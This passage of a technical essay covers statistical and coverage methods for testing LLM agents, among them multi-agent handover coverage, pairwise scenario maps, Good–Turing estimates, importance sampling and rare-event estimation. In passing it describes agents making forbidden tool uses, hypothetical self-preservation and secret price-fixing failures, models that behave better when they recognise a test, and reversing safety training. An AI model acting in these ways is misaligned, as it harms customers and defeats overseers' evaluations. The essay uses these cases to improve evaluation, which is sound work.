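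When several agents share the work, the tester can also count the handovers between them. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, extract a graph of agents, tools and handovers from the source code. In their customer-service example, a first agent passes travellers either to one that answers questions or to one that changes seats. Each of the two tools is allowed for one agent and forbidden to the other two. This gives 13 items to cover: three agents, two allowed uses of a tool, four forbidden uses and four handovers.

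For each item, a language model writes a customer request that should trigger it. The program runs the request, checks the trace for the item, and returns the result to the model, which gets up to five attempts. In another system, an assistant answered the first three requests for help in Spanish itself and handed over to the Spanish-speaking agent only on the fourth.

Across ten systems, the requests triggered 45 of 65 allowed tool uses and 31 of 41 handovers. The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, which don't match its detailed results. Most misses involved long chains of handovers, agents with overlapping jobs, or tools that the test program couldn't call.

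The requests also led agents to make 23 of 248 forbidden tool uses. Agents did not break the other 225 restrictions, but each was tested at most five times, in a single experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, so some may still fail. A test suite that covered only permitted tool uses would have missed all 23.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh state that full coverage doesn't show that the agents behaved correctly. When they made a tool return garbled data, an agent sometimes turned it into a plausible answer, and the run still passed because the agent had called the right tool and hadn't crashed. Huo and colleagues consider it an open problem to define how much coverage of whole traces is enough.

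### Why testers settle for pairs

Features of the situation are easier to control, because the generator sets them. Hollander (2026), on the blog of Foretellix, suggests six dimensions for testing whether a model behaves ethically: the type of temptation, what the model knows, any complicating factors, the model's role, the severity of the situation, and the principle at stake. Suppose each dimension has five values. The numbers of full combinations and of pairs of values are then

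$$5^6 = 15{,}625 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \binom{6}{2}\times 5^2 = 15 \times 25 = 375.$$

Every run includes 15 pairs of values, one for each pair of dimensions. If the generator draws all values uniformly, a particular pair of values is still missing after 100 runs with probability $(1 - 1/25)^{100} \approx 1.7\%$, so about six of the 375 possible pairs are missing on average. About 220 random runs are needed for a 95% chance of covering them all.

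A *covering array* is a set of scenarios chosen to include every pair. Here 25 scenarios are enough, because each contains 15 pairs and they can be chosen so that no pair appears twice. Together they cover all 375 pairs (25 × 15). The table compares these 25 scenarios with 100 random runs.

| | Pairs | Triples | Full combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 375 | 2,500 | 15,625 |
| Seen in 25 chosen scenarios | 375 | 500 | 25 |
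| Seen in 100 random runs | about 369 | about 1,380 | about 100 |

Running all 15,625 combinations would cost only $3,125 at 20 cents a run, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions instead of six, there would be about 95 trillion combinations, compared with only 4,750 pairs of values.

Testing pairs of settings is also popular because it catches many bugs in ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) reviewed several sets of failure reports in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing all pairs of settings would have revealed 97% of the flaws. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.

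But testing pairs worked less well on planning software for a NASA spacecraft, where it exposed over 80% of the bugs in the planning but only about half of those in the engine and interfaces. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says that testing pairs is not enough and recommends testing combinations of four to six factors. Covering every combination of four of Hollander's six dimensions would take at least 625 runs.

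A refund agent that fails only for a customer with two cards, an earlier refund and a new address could pass a test of every pair of features. Testing pairs also ignores the order of events. A customer who asks for a refund and then cancels the request has the same features as one who cancels a request and then asks again. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may be less suited to software that depends on sequences of events, and a conversation is a sequence of events.

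It's also uncertain whether the evidence applies to language models. A bug in ordinary code is often in a branch whose condition checks only a few variables. A language model's output depends on the whole conversation, so a failure might require many small details together. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial testing assumes most failures come from interactions among a few factors. Researchers have already applied the method to neural networks, but the failure reports above all come from conventional software.

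Another drawback of covering arrays for testing agents is that each pair may appear only once. If a pair makes the agent fail in 10% of runs, a single run will miss the failure 90% of the time. Random runs repeat the pairs and vary the rest of the scenario, so they are less wasteful for agents than they look in the table.

### Hollander's coverage map

Hollander's proposal is mainly about training. Anthropic had reported that teaching Claude principles, through explanatory documents and fictional stories, improved its behaviour much more than training it on demonstrations of good behaviour. Hollander suggests using one coverage map to decide both which stories to write and which situations to test. His hardest case is an "AI CEO", a model trained over long tasks to run a business. Withholding information or timing an announcement can be good management but can also come close to deception.

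The map initially covers single dimensions or pairs of dimensions, while the generator randomizes everything else. For each bucket, the map records the number of runs as a share of the target and how often the model failed. The percentages in Hollander's three example buckets are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

| Example bucket | Failure rate | Runs done, as a share of the target |
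|---|---|---|
| An AI researcher tempted by reputation | 5.2% | 95% |
| An AI assistant tempted by self-preservation | 1.1% | 100% |
| An AI CEO tempted by profit | 0.5% | 23% |

The AI CEO bucket has the lowest failure rate, 0.5%, but it has had less than a quarter of its planned runs. If the target were 1,000 runs per bucket, that rate would mean about one failure in 230 runs, which is too little evidence to call the bucket the safest.

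The proposed process goes through these steps:

1. Write a few stories for each bucket and train the model on them.
2. Test the model and assign every result to its bucket.
3. Where it fails, train it more on that general area and test again.
4. Train the model on long tasks with reinforcement learning, then test every bucket again, because this stage may undo some of the earlier training.
5. Repair the buckets that got worse. If that doesn't work, go back to the model from before step 4, repair it there, and repeat the expensive training.
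6. Decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

The tester refines the map during testing. If two dimensions interact strongly, the map can include all combinations of their values. If it matters whether a profit is short-term or long-term, the tester can split "profit" into two values. Some buckets need more runs than others. A failure may also reveal a dimension nobody had considered, such as coordination between several agents. Anyone can test a hunch by adding a dimension to a copy of the map, then discard the copy if they find nothing.

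Suppose the AI CEO secretly agrees on prices with a competitor in one or two runs. Hollander would first generate many variations of those runs to see how large the problem area is. If the map had a category for price-fixing, the model probably needed more training on it. If nobody had thought of price-fixing, the specification has a gap, and somebody has to add price-fixing to the map before writing new stories. In both cases, the new stories should cover the whole area, not only the runs that failed.

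A commenter named David objected that this mapping is largely unnecessary if a developer relies on the model's good character, as he believes Anthropic does. He argued that nobody expects a chief executive to become more ethical by experiencing more situations. He still saw a use for the mapping in checking whether later reinforcement learning damages the model's character.

Hollander replied that the map is meant to show where the character training worked and where it failed unnoticed, not to make the model more ethical. He argued that a developer who relies on character needs the map more, because "be of good character" doesn't explicitly cover price-fixing or rules that change halfway through a campaign. This is a good answer for testing, since a developer who trains a model to be virtuous still has to find out whether it is virtuous under pressure. It is a weaker defence of writing stories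 bucket by bucket, because a model with a sound grasp of the principles might not need a story about price-fixing. Only an experiment could show whether the extra stories help.

Hollander thinks the number of dimensions may be the hardest problem. An AI CEO could run a restaurant or a chain of vending machines, and each has its own temptations. He suggests a separate map for each type of business, or a map organized by types of harm, but he isn't sure either is practical. A shop's refund agent is much easier to map because its job is narrow.

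He also thinks failure rates stop being meaningful when an adversary can pick the worst case. Suppose a certain sentence always persuades the refund agent to pay, and the generator produces it once in a million conversations. The map will show a failure rate of almost zero, but a fraudster who discovers the sentence will use it every time, so the failure rate for that fraudster is 100%. Hollander therefore expects coverage to help more with accidental failures than with attacks, and to help little against a capable model that is already misaligned and can recognize tests.

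### Estimating what the runs haven't shown

Nobody can list in advance everything that an agent might do. But if many behaviours have turned up only once in the runs, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet.

The *Good–Turing estimate*, which goes back to Alan Turing's work on German codes in the Second World War, turns this clue into a number. If $n$ runs include $f_1$ behaviours that occurred exactly once, then

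$$\Pr(\text{the next run shows a new behaviour}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

The reason is that if we leave out one of the $n$ runs, its behaviour is missing from the others only if it occurred exactly once. This is true of $f_1$ of the $n$ runs, so the probability that the next run shows a new behaviour should be about $f_1/n$.

*STADS* (2018) applies this estimate to fuzzing by treating each behaviour as a species and each test as a caught animal. Suppose the tester runs the refund agent once in each of 1,000 independently drawn scenarios and counts each distinct sequence of tool calls as one behaviour. If the tester sees 40 different sequences, 12 of them only once, the chance that the next run produces a new sequence is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%. Finding a new one would take about 83 more runs on average, costing $17.

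A related formula, called Chao1, estimates how many behaviours there are in total. If $d$ is the number seen so far and $f_2$ is the number seen exactly twice, the estimate is

$$d + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 40 + \frac{12^2}{2 \times 4} = 58.$$

*AgentAssay* uses this formula to measure path coverage when the total number of paths is unknown. In the example, the runs covered 40 of an estimated 58 sequences, or 69%. The other 18 would together appear in only about 1.2% of runs. According to *STADS*, Chao1 is best treated as a lower bound on the total when many behaviours are still unseen, so the true coverage may be lower than 69%.

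If none of the 1,000 runs failed, the 1.2% is also an estimated upper limit on the rate of failures that the checker can recognize, because any such failure would have to be something the runs haven't yet shown.

The estimate's mean squared error is less than $1/n$, so for 1,000 runs the typical error is at most about three percentage points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a bound that holds for any distribution with 95% confidence, but it is much looser. For 1,000 runs it allows an error of 16 points, so the tester could be sure only that the chance of something new is below about 17%. Reducing the guaranteed error to one point would take about 257,000 runs.

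The estimate also depends on what the tester counts as a different behaviour. If any difference in the wording of the agent's replies counts, almost every run will be unique and the estimate will be close to 100%. If the tester records only whether the agent paid, both outcomes will soon appear many times and the estimate will be zero.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show the same effect in data from wearable motion sensors. They divided 14 activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity, which produced 78 states from the same recordings. With even finer divisions, about 95% of the data belonged to states with fewer than five examples. They got a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis and present the agreement as evidence that the method is general, but sufficiently fine divisions would give a high figure for almost any data set. For the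 refund agent, the tester should distinguish behaviours only where the difference could matter, such as whether verification came before payment.

Good–Turing also assumes that the chance of each behaviour stays the same throughout the runs, and a steered search breaks this assumption. In one *STADS* example, code coverage of an image library was forecast, from the first ten minutes of fuzzing, to reach 71.7% five minutes later. It reached 83.3%, because the fuzzer had changed where it was searching. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) presents estimators that allow for such changes. A tester can also avoid the problem by making some runs independent draws and applying the ordinary estimate only to those. Repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent draws either, so only one of them should count.

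Even a perfect estimate describes only what the generator can produce. *STADS* compares this to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. The small refund generator from earlier sets every previous refund to zero or to the full payment. After enough runs, the estimated chance of new behaviour would approach zero, even though the agent had never been tested on a partial refund.

### From the test mix to real customers

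Even when the generator covers the right situations, it usually produces them in the wrong proportions. If the tester knows how common each situation is in the deployment distribution, a weighted average can correct for this. Let $q_b$ be the share of real conversations that belong in bucket $b$, and $r_b$ the failure rate that the tests found there. The estimated failure rate in real use is then

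$$\sum_b q_b\, r_b.$$

The shop might have these figures:

| Situation | Share of test runs | Share of real chats | Failure rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 20% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Close to the 30-day limit | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| Order already refunded | 30% | 1% | 5% |

The agent failed in 2.5% of all test runs, but the weighted estimate for real chats is 0.32%. At 20,000 conversations a day, that is about 64 failures. Orders with an earlier refund have the highest failure rate but would cause only 10 of these failures, while requests close to the time limit would cause 36. A shop that wants fewer mistakes should probably start with the time limit.

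This correction assumes that a bucket's failure rate is the same in tests and in real use. The rates will differ if real customers near the limit are more confused than simulated ones, or more often have two cards. The tester can split the bucket further, but then needs enough runs and real chats in each part.

The formula also leaves out any conversation that fits no bucket. Suppose 2% of real chats fit no bucket, and the table describes the other 98%. If the agent handled all of the unmatched chats correctly, the overall failure rate would be about 0.31%. If it failed in all of them, the rate would be 2.3%. The tests can't narrow this range, because they contain no such conversations.

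Testers can estimate how much of real use the map leaves out by having people or a language model sort a random sample of real chats into the buckets and measuring the share that fits none. Hollander recommends monitoring which buckets a released model encounters and feeding the results back into training and testing. If real use differs greatly from what the testers assumed, he would consider halting the deployment.

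A new agent has no real chats to draw on, but the shop may have years of conversations between customers and human staff. Customers may write differently to a machine, so these records are only a starting point. Complaints can also suggest scenarios. Hollander says testers of self-driving cars often search public accident databases for ideas, and he suggests reading antitrust cases for the AI CEO. For the refund agent, the tester could read records of disputed card payments and check whether the generator can produce each situation. If it can't, more runs won't cover that situation until somebody adds a field, a tool or a new kind of customer.

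### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, compared 295,624 sets of tests for eight open-source programs. They conclude that the share of value combinations a set covers is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults, but found that other properties of the set can substantially affect how well such measures work. Size is a likely complication, because larger sets tend to cover more combinations and find more faults. A tester who can run only a fixed number of tests needs to compare sets of the same size.

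Across the ten agents that Xiong and colleagues studied, how much of the model-dependent code the tests run is also closely linked to the share of planted faults they catch. Ranking the agents by each measure gives the same order, except that one neighbouring pair is swapped. Some of this agreement is inevitable, because a test can't catch a fault in code it never runs.

Their other results show that line coverage can be a poor guide to how many bugs a tool finds. The researchers built a tool called HarnessTester, which writes new tests for this code and tries to make the faked replies follow the rules that the rest of the agent expects. It raised line coverage by 26 percentage points on average, compared with about 14 for the best competing tools. In a separate experiment on 250 old bugs, HarnessTester found 43 and the competing tools found 2. Even HarnessTester missed 83% of the bugs, although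 each tool was told which function or class contained the bug.

The steered searches described earlier give mixed evidence for whole conversations with a live model. AgentEval reached more boundaries but found few extra faults, U-Fuzz found many more failures with about the same coverage, and FLARE's advantage probably came mainly from its checker.

A coverage percentage is also a poor measure of the work that remains. *Supervised Learning for Coverage-Directed Test Selection in Simulation-Based Verification* (Masamba, Eder and Blackmore, 2022) reports that random tests of a radar processor typically reach 90% of the listed situations after about 5,000 tests. Covering the last 10% takes nearly all of the two million tests needed for full coverage. Many of those situations combine three settings, and random tests mostly repeat the ones that are easy to reach. If the refund agent's map is stuck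 at 90%, the tester should check which buckets are empty before running more random tests. The tester should remove any that are impossible, and can fill many of the others directly by adding a constraint to the generator.

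## Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

If the refund agent gets through 1,000 independently drawn scenarios without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as three in 1,000. When the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all pass is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5% at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of $n$ runs fails, $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound on the agent's failure rate, because an agent with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of $n$ runs. If one run fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

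Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs, which cost $6,000, or about 47,000 runs if one fails. The tester should choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good weakens the guarantee.

Measuring the failure rate takes far more runs than setting an upper limit on it. The typical error, as a fraction of the estimate, is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen. With 100 failures, the 95% confidence interval extends about 20% either side of the estimate. If one run in 10,000 fails, seeing 100 failures takes about a million runs and costs $200,000.

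When neither of two agents fails during testing, the results also can't show which is better. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a model to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. In 2,000 runs each, the original and trained models typically produced no failures, and it took a few hundred thousand runs to determine whether the training had helped. The paper also cites an evaluation of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that found no case of one type of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. By the formula above, the true rate could be as high as one in 930.

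### Repeated runs of one scenario

Ten runs of one scenario share its order, its customer and its difficulties, so they reveal less about the average failure rate than single runs of ten scenarios. If every scenario gets $m$ runs, and the outcomes of two runs of the same scenario have correlation $\rho$, then $N$ runs carry about as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

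independent ones. A correlation of 0 means that the choice of scenario makes no difference, and 1 means that it settles the outcome. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, 10,000 runs count as only 10,000/5.5, or about 1,800. If they all pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 600 instead of one in 3,300.

When every run passes, the results can't be used to estimate the correlation between runs of the same scenario. The cautious choice is to count each scenario once, which leaves 1,000 independent runs in this example. A tester who wants an average failure rate does better to run new scenarios, since repeating an old one uses just as much of the testing budget.

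Repeated runs help identify which scenarios the agent handles unreliably. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave two small models 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, first five times each and then 150 times. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290.

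Some of those extra prompts may be false alarms. The judge agreed with a human reviewer on 80% of 200 answers. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 has a 14% chance of flagging at least one of 150 safe answers, so repeating a harmless prompt many times can make it look unreliable.

Broadwater and Broadwater also used the first five runs to train a program that predicts which prompts will fail, then applied it to the prompts that had not yet failed. For Qwen, 41% of the prompts that the program ranked in the riskiest tenth failed in the longer test, compared with 16% of all the prompts it ranked. A tester who can afford to repeat only some refund scenarios could choose them the same way.

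### Succeeding every time

*Pass^k* is the chance that an agent succeeds in all $k$ runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. If there are $T$ tasks and the agent succeeds in a single run of task $i$ with probability $s_i$, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} s_i^{\,k}.$$

Yao and colleagues used this measure and found that GPT-4o was much less reliable over eight runs of a retail task than in a single run.

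Raising each task's observed success rate to the power *k* overestimates pass^*k* on average. Suppose the agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, and the tester wants pass^8, the chance that eight runs all succeed. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and nine of them leave out the failure, so the estimate for that task is 9/45, or 20%. Raising 0.9 to the eighth power would give 43%. The tester then averages the subset-based estimates over all tasks.

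This average can hide a few very unreliable tasks. Suppose two agents each face 100 tasks. Agent A succeeds 98% of the time on every task. Agent B always succeeds on 96 tasks but only half the time on the other four. Both succeed in 98% of single runs. Pass^8 is 85% for A and 96% for B, so B looks more reliable, yet a customer with one of those four tasks has a 50% chance of a wrong result. As *k* grows, pass^k approaches the share of tasks on which the agent never fails, but it doesn't identify the others, so the tester should list the worst tasks separately.

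### Longer tasks

An agent has more chances to fail in a long task than in a short one. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) measured this effect with 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two agent designs, completing 23,392 runs in total. The table shows the average single-run success rate with the simpler design.

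| Time a person would need | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% |

Most of the drop comes at the shorter lengths, and the longest tasks were no harder on average than those in the next-longest group. The type of work mattered more. The average partial-credit score for software tasks fell from 0.90 for the shortest to 0.44 for the longest, while the score for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. For a refund agent, the number of tool calls is therefore probably a better measure of task length than the time a human employee would need.

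Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than it would if every step had the same independent chance of error. On that assumption, the success rate on a task four times as long should be the fourth power of the rate on the short one. They report that this predicts 33% for Qwen3 30B on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, where it achieved 22%. But the same calculation predicts too low a rate for eight of the ten models, including DeepSeek V3, which achieved 85% against a predicted 74%. The study therefore shows that agents are usually less reliable on longer tasks, but not that their success generally falls faster than it would with independent errors.

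A ranking of models based on short tasks can also be wrong for longer ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, 94.9%, but fell to 66.7% on the longest, well behind three models that it had narrowly beaten. Part of such a drop may occur because the test stopped a run once the model had read 120,000 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word).

Missing runs can bias a rate as well. In a pilot, three models on free plans finished the short tasks but ran out of daily quota before the long ones, which inflated their success rates by up to 15%. A tester who drops refund conversations that time out may introduce the same bias, because long disputes are the most likely to time out.

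### Importance sampling

A tester can run risky scenarios more often than they occur and still recover the overall failure rate. *Importance sampling* does this by giving each run a weight. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in the ordinary mix and $q(x)$ its probability in the mix that the tester actually runs, called the *proposal*. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. If the tester draws $n$ scenarios from $q$, the estimated failure rate in the ordinary mix is

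$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F(x_i).$$

Take the customers with two cards, an earlier refund and a new address, who make up one scenario in 1,000. Suppose the agent fails with 10% of them and never with anyone else, so its overall failure rate is one in 10,000. The tester gives these customers half of 1,000 runs:

| | Two cards, earlier refund, new address | Everyone else |
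|---|---|---|
| Share of the ordinary mix | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of the test runs | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each run | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Failures in 1,000 runs | 50 | 0 |

Weighting each of the 50 failures by 0.002 and dividing by the 1,000 runs gives an estimated failure rate of 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which is correct. These runs cost $200. Seeing 50 failures without changing the mix of scenarios would take about 500,000 runs and cost $100,000.

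Now suppose that the agent also fails in 10% of conversations in Spanish. These make up one in 200 of all conversations, but the proposal leaves them out. The true failure rate is then six in 10,000, while the test still gives an estimate of one in 10,000, with a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 1.3 in 10,000. More runs would narrow this range but would not correct the estimate.

A proposal that includes Spanish speakers too rarely is almost as bad. If they appear once in 10,000 test runs, the formula is correct on average, but about 90% of 1,000-run experiments will include none. If one does appear and the agent fails, that run has a weight of 50 and adds five percentage points to the estimate.

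Testers often judge a proposal by how evenly the weights are spread. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that this check can't reveal failures the sample missed, because the weights of those failures never enter the calculation. Drawing half of the runs from the ordinary mix partly helps, because no weight can then exceed 2 and no single run can distort the result much. But the test still finds failures that the proposal neglects no faster than ordinary sampling would.

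All of this works for scenarios without access to the agent's model, because the tester wrote the generator and can calculate both probabilities. The tester usually no longer knows these probabilities when a search keeps changing its mix of scenarios in response to failures.

### Forecasting from the riskiest scenarios

In work from Anthropic, Jones and colleagues forecast the failure probability of the riskiest prompt in a large set from measurements on a small one. They first measure how likely each prompt in the small set is to produce the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. According to extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If one prompt in $n$ has a score of $\psi$ or more, then

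$$\ln\frac{1}{n} \approx a\psi + b.$$

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger values of $n$.

For example, suppose one in 100 refund scenarios makes the agent fail at least 0.01% of the time, and one in 1,000 makes it fail at least 0.1% of the time. Extending the line gives a failure rate of at least about 0.56% for one in 10,000 scenarios and about 2% for one in 100,000. A shop that had tested only 1,000 scenarios could therefore expect to meet some much riskier ones.

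Most of the tests concerned requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of the behaviour on any single prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. In most of these tests, the behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence, because the probability of a given sentence can be calculated directly from the model's word probabilities.

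In a smaller experiment that did not require such access, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Measuring a refund agent's failure probabilities near 0.1% by counting failures takes at least 1,000 runs per scenario, which would cost $200,000 for 1,000 scenarios. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the riskiest, but this helps only once some scenarios have failed often enough to stand out.

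### Estimating rare responses to one prompt

Even in a fixed scenario, an agent can fail because of the words it happens to sample. The methods below estimate how often a model gives a particular kind of response to one prompt.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues estimated how often a tiny language model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, February 2026). Their program cuts a finished story at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps one of the two versions, using a rule that favours harder text. The program makes the rule favour harder text more strongly in stages, and a final calculation combines the results of the stages and removes the effect of this preference.

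With the same number of generated tokens, this method covered much more extreme stories than direct sampling, including one that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. It also estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. But the researchers had no independent figures to check the lowest estimates against, and some estimates changed by nearly 100% when they doubled the length of the search.

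The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the rare event. When Yang and colleagues tried it on the appearance of particular words, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000, even with somewhat more computing than their own method used. Like the appearance of a particular word, a wrong refund happens with little warning.

**Iterative unalignment**, which Yang and colleagues presented in September, trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event often. The training rewards steps towards the event and penalizes departures from the original model, adjusting the penalty automatically. The method then samples responses from the copy and applies importance weights, using the probability that each model gives to the whole response.

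The researchers tested this on 319 rare events, most of them the appearance of a particular word in up to 50 tokens of text. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, GPT-2 Small needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true value 95% of the time. Direct sampling would need about 92 million. Including the computing used to train the copy, the method reduced total computing about 950-fold.

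Events that combine several conditions were much harder to estimate. When three words had to appear in any order, the largest total saving in computation was 11-fold, and direct sampling took less computation for four of the five combinations tested. A refund failure usually combines several steps too. A tenfold margin of error is also wide. For a shop with 20,000 conversations a day, an estimate of two failures a day could mean anything from one every five days to 20 a day.

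**Weighted ensembles.** *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that doesn't require training a second model. A program pauses many responses partway through, copies those that look likely to end in the rare event, and drops some of the others. Suppose 100 unfinished responses each have a weight of 1%, and five look promising. The program might turn those five into 50 copies weighted 0.1% each and cut the other 95 to 50, weighted 1.9% each. The original model then continues each response. The estimate is the total weight of the finished responses that show the event. It is correct on average however the program sorts the responses, but poor sorting makes it noisier.

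On one prompt for a children's story, the best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling at estimating how often the model writes something toxic. A version that sorted only by the toxicity of the text so far was less than half as efficient as direct sampling. The best version's average estimate was within 4% of the reference rate, but this agreement is partly luck, because the reference rate came from about 13 toxic stories in a million and is uncertain by more than 25%.

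After sampling, the researchers also lowered the toxicity threshold so that more stories counted as failures. Estimates from two methods with specially trained proposals were then about 60% too low, because those methods had concentrated on the most toxic stories and missed many of the newly included ones. The weighted-ensemble estimates stayed within 15% of the reference. This stability would help a shop that decides after a test that small overpayments also count as failures.

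**Reversing safety training.** Reichherzer and colleagues use two versions of a model, one from before and one from after the training that made a failure rare. They compare the two versions' predictions for each word and shift the predictions in the opposite direction to the training until failures become common. They measure the failure rate at that point and how quickly it changes with the size of the shift, then extrapolate back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. Each estimate used up to about 1,000 labelled responses, and the rates were as low as one in 100,000.

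The best method may depend on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared estimators on single-word outputs of small models. Their own method usually did better when the two kinds of error counted about equally, but another method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted more. A team deciding whether to release an agent would probably prefer an overestimate. Parulekar and Liu also found that methods that search through possible inputs often find no failures and so estimate the rate as zero.

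Researchers tested all of these methods on single responses, and none on an agent that uses tools over several steps. The methods also need different kinds of access to the model:

| Method | Access needed | Comparison with direct measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value forecasting | Word probabilities, or many answers per prompt | Measured probabilities for up to 90,000 prompts |
| Rewriting | Only responses, including continuations of partial ones | 4.2 million direct samples, with an equal token budget |
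| Iterative unalignment | The model's weights | Sample counts needed for equal accuracy, with most true rates calculated from word probabilities |
| Weighted ensembles | Internal activations for the best versions, or only a score for partial text | About a million direct samples for stories and 10,000 for harmful requests |
| Reversing safety training | Word probabilities from two versions of the model | Separate direct counts of failures |

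A shop that rents its model from a provider usually can't see the weights or activations. Weighted ensembles seem the easiest to adapt, because the test program could pause a refund conversation after a tool call, copy the shop's database along with the messages, and continue each copy separately. It would be difficult to recognize which conversations are likely to lead to a wrong payment before the agent makes one.

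### What a stated rate assumes

Suppose the refund agent passes 30,000 independent runs, and the tester reports a failure rate below one in 10,000. That figure applies to the generator's mix of scenarios, which may differ from the mix in deployment. Weighting the runs to match deployment corrects only for the differences that the shop knows about.

The figure also assumes that the checker catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, 30,000 clean runs rule out only rates above one in 5,000. If the checker raises false alarms, people have to review every flagged run before the tester can report zero failures. When failures are more common, the tester can instead correct the measured rate for the checker's errors.

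A failure rate estimated from tests applies in use only if the agent behaves the same way in both. If the agent behaves better when it notices a test, the estimate will be too low, and more test runs won't correct it. A new model version or a change to the agent's instructions can also make an old estimate obsolete.

The shop can check some of these assumptions after release. At 20,000 conversations a day, it will have 30,000 real ones within two days. These will have the right mix of customers, and there will be no simulation for the agent to recognize. The checker can still make mistakes, and any wrong refund it finds will already have cost the shop money.
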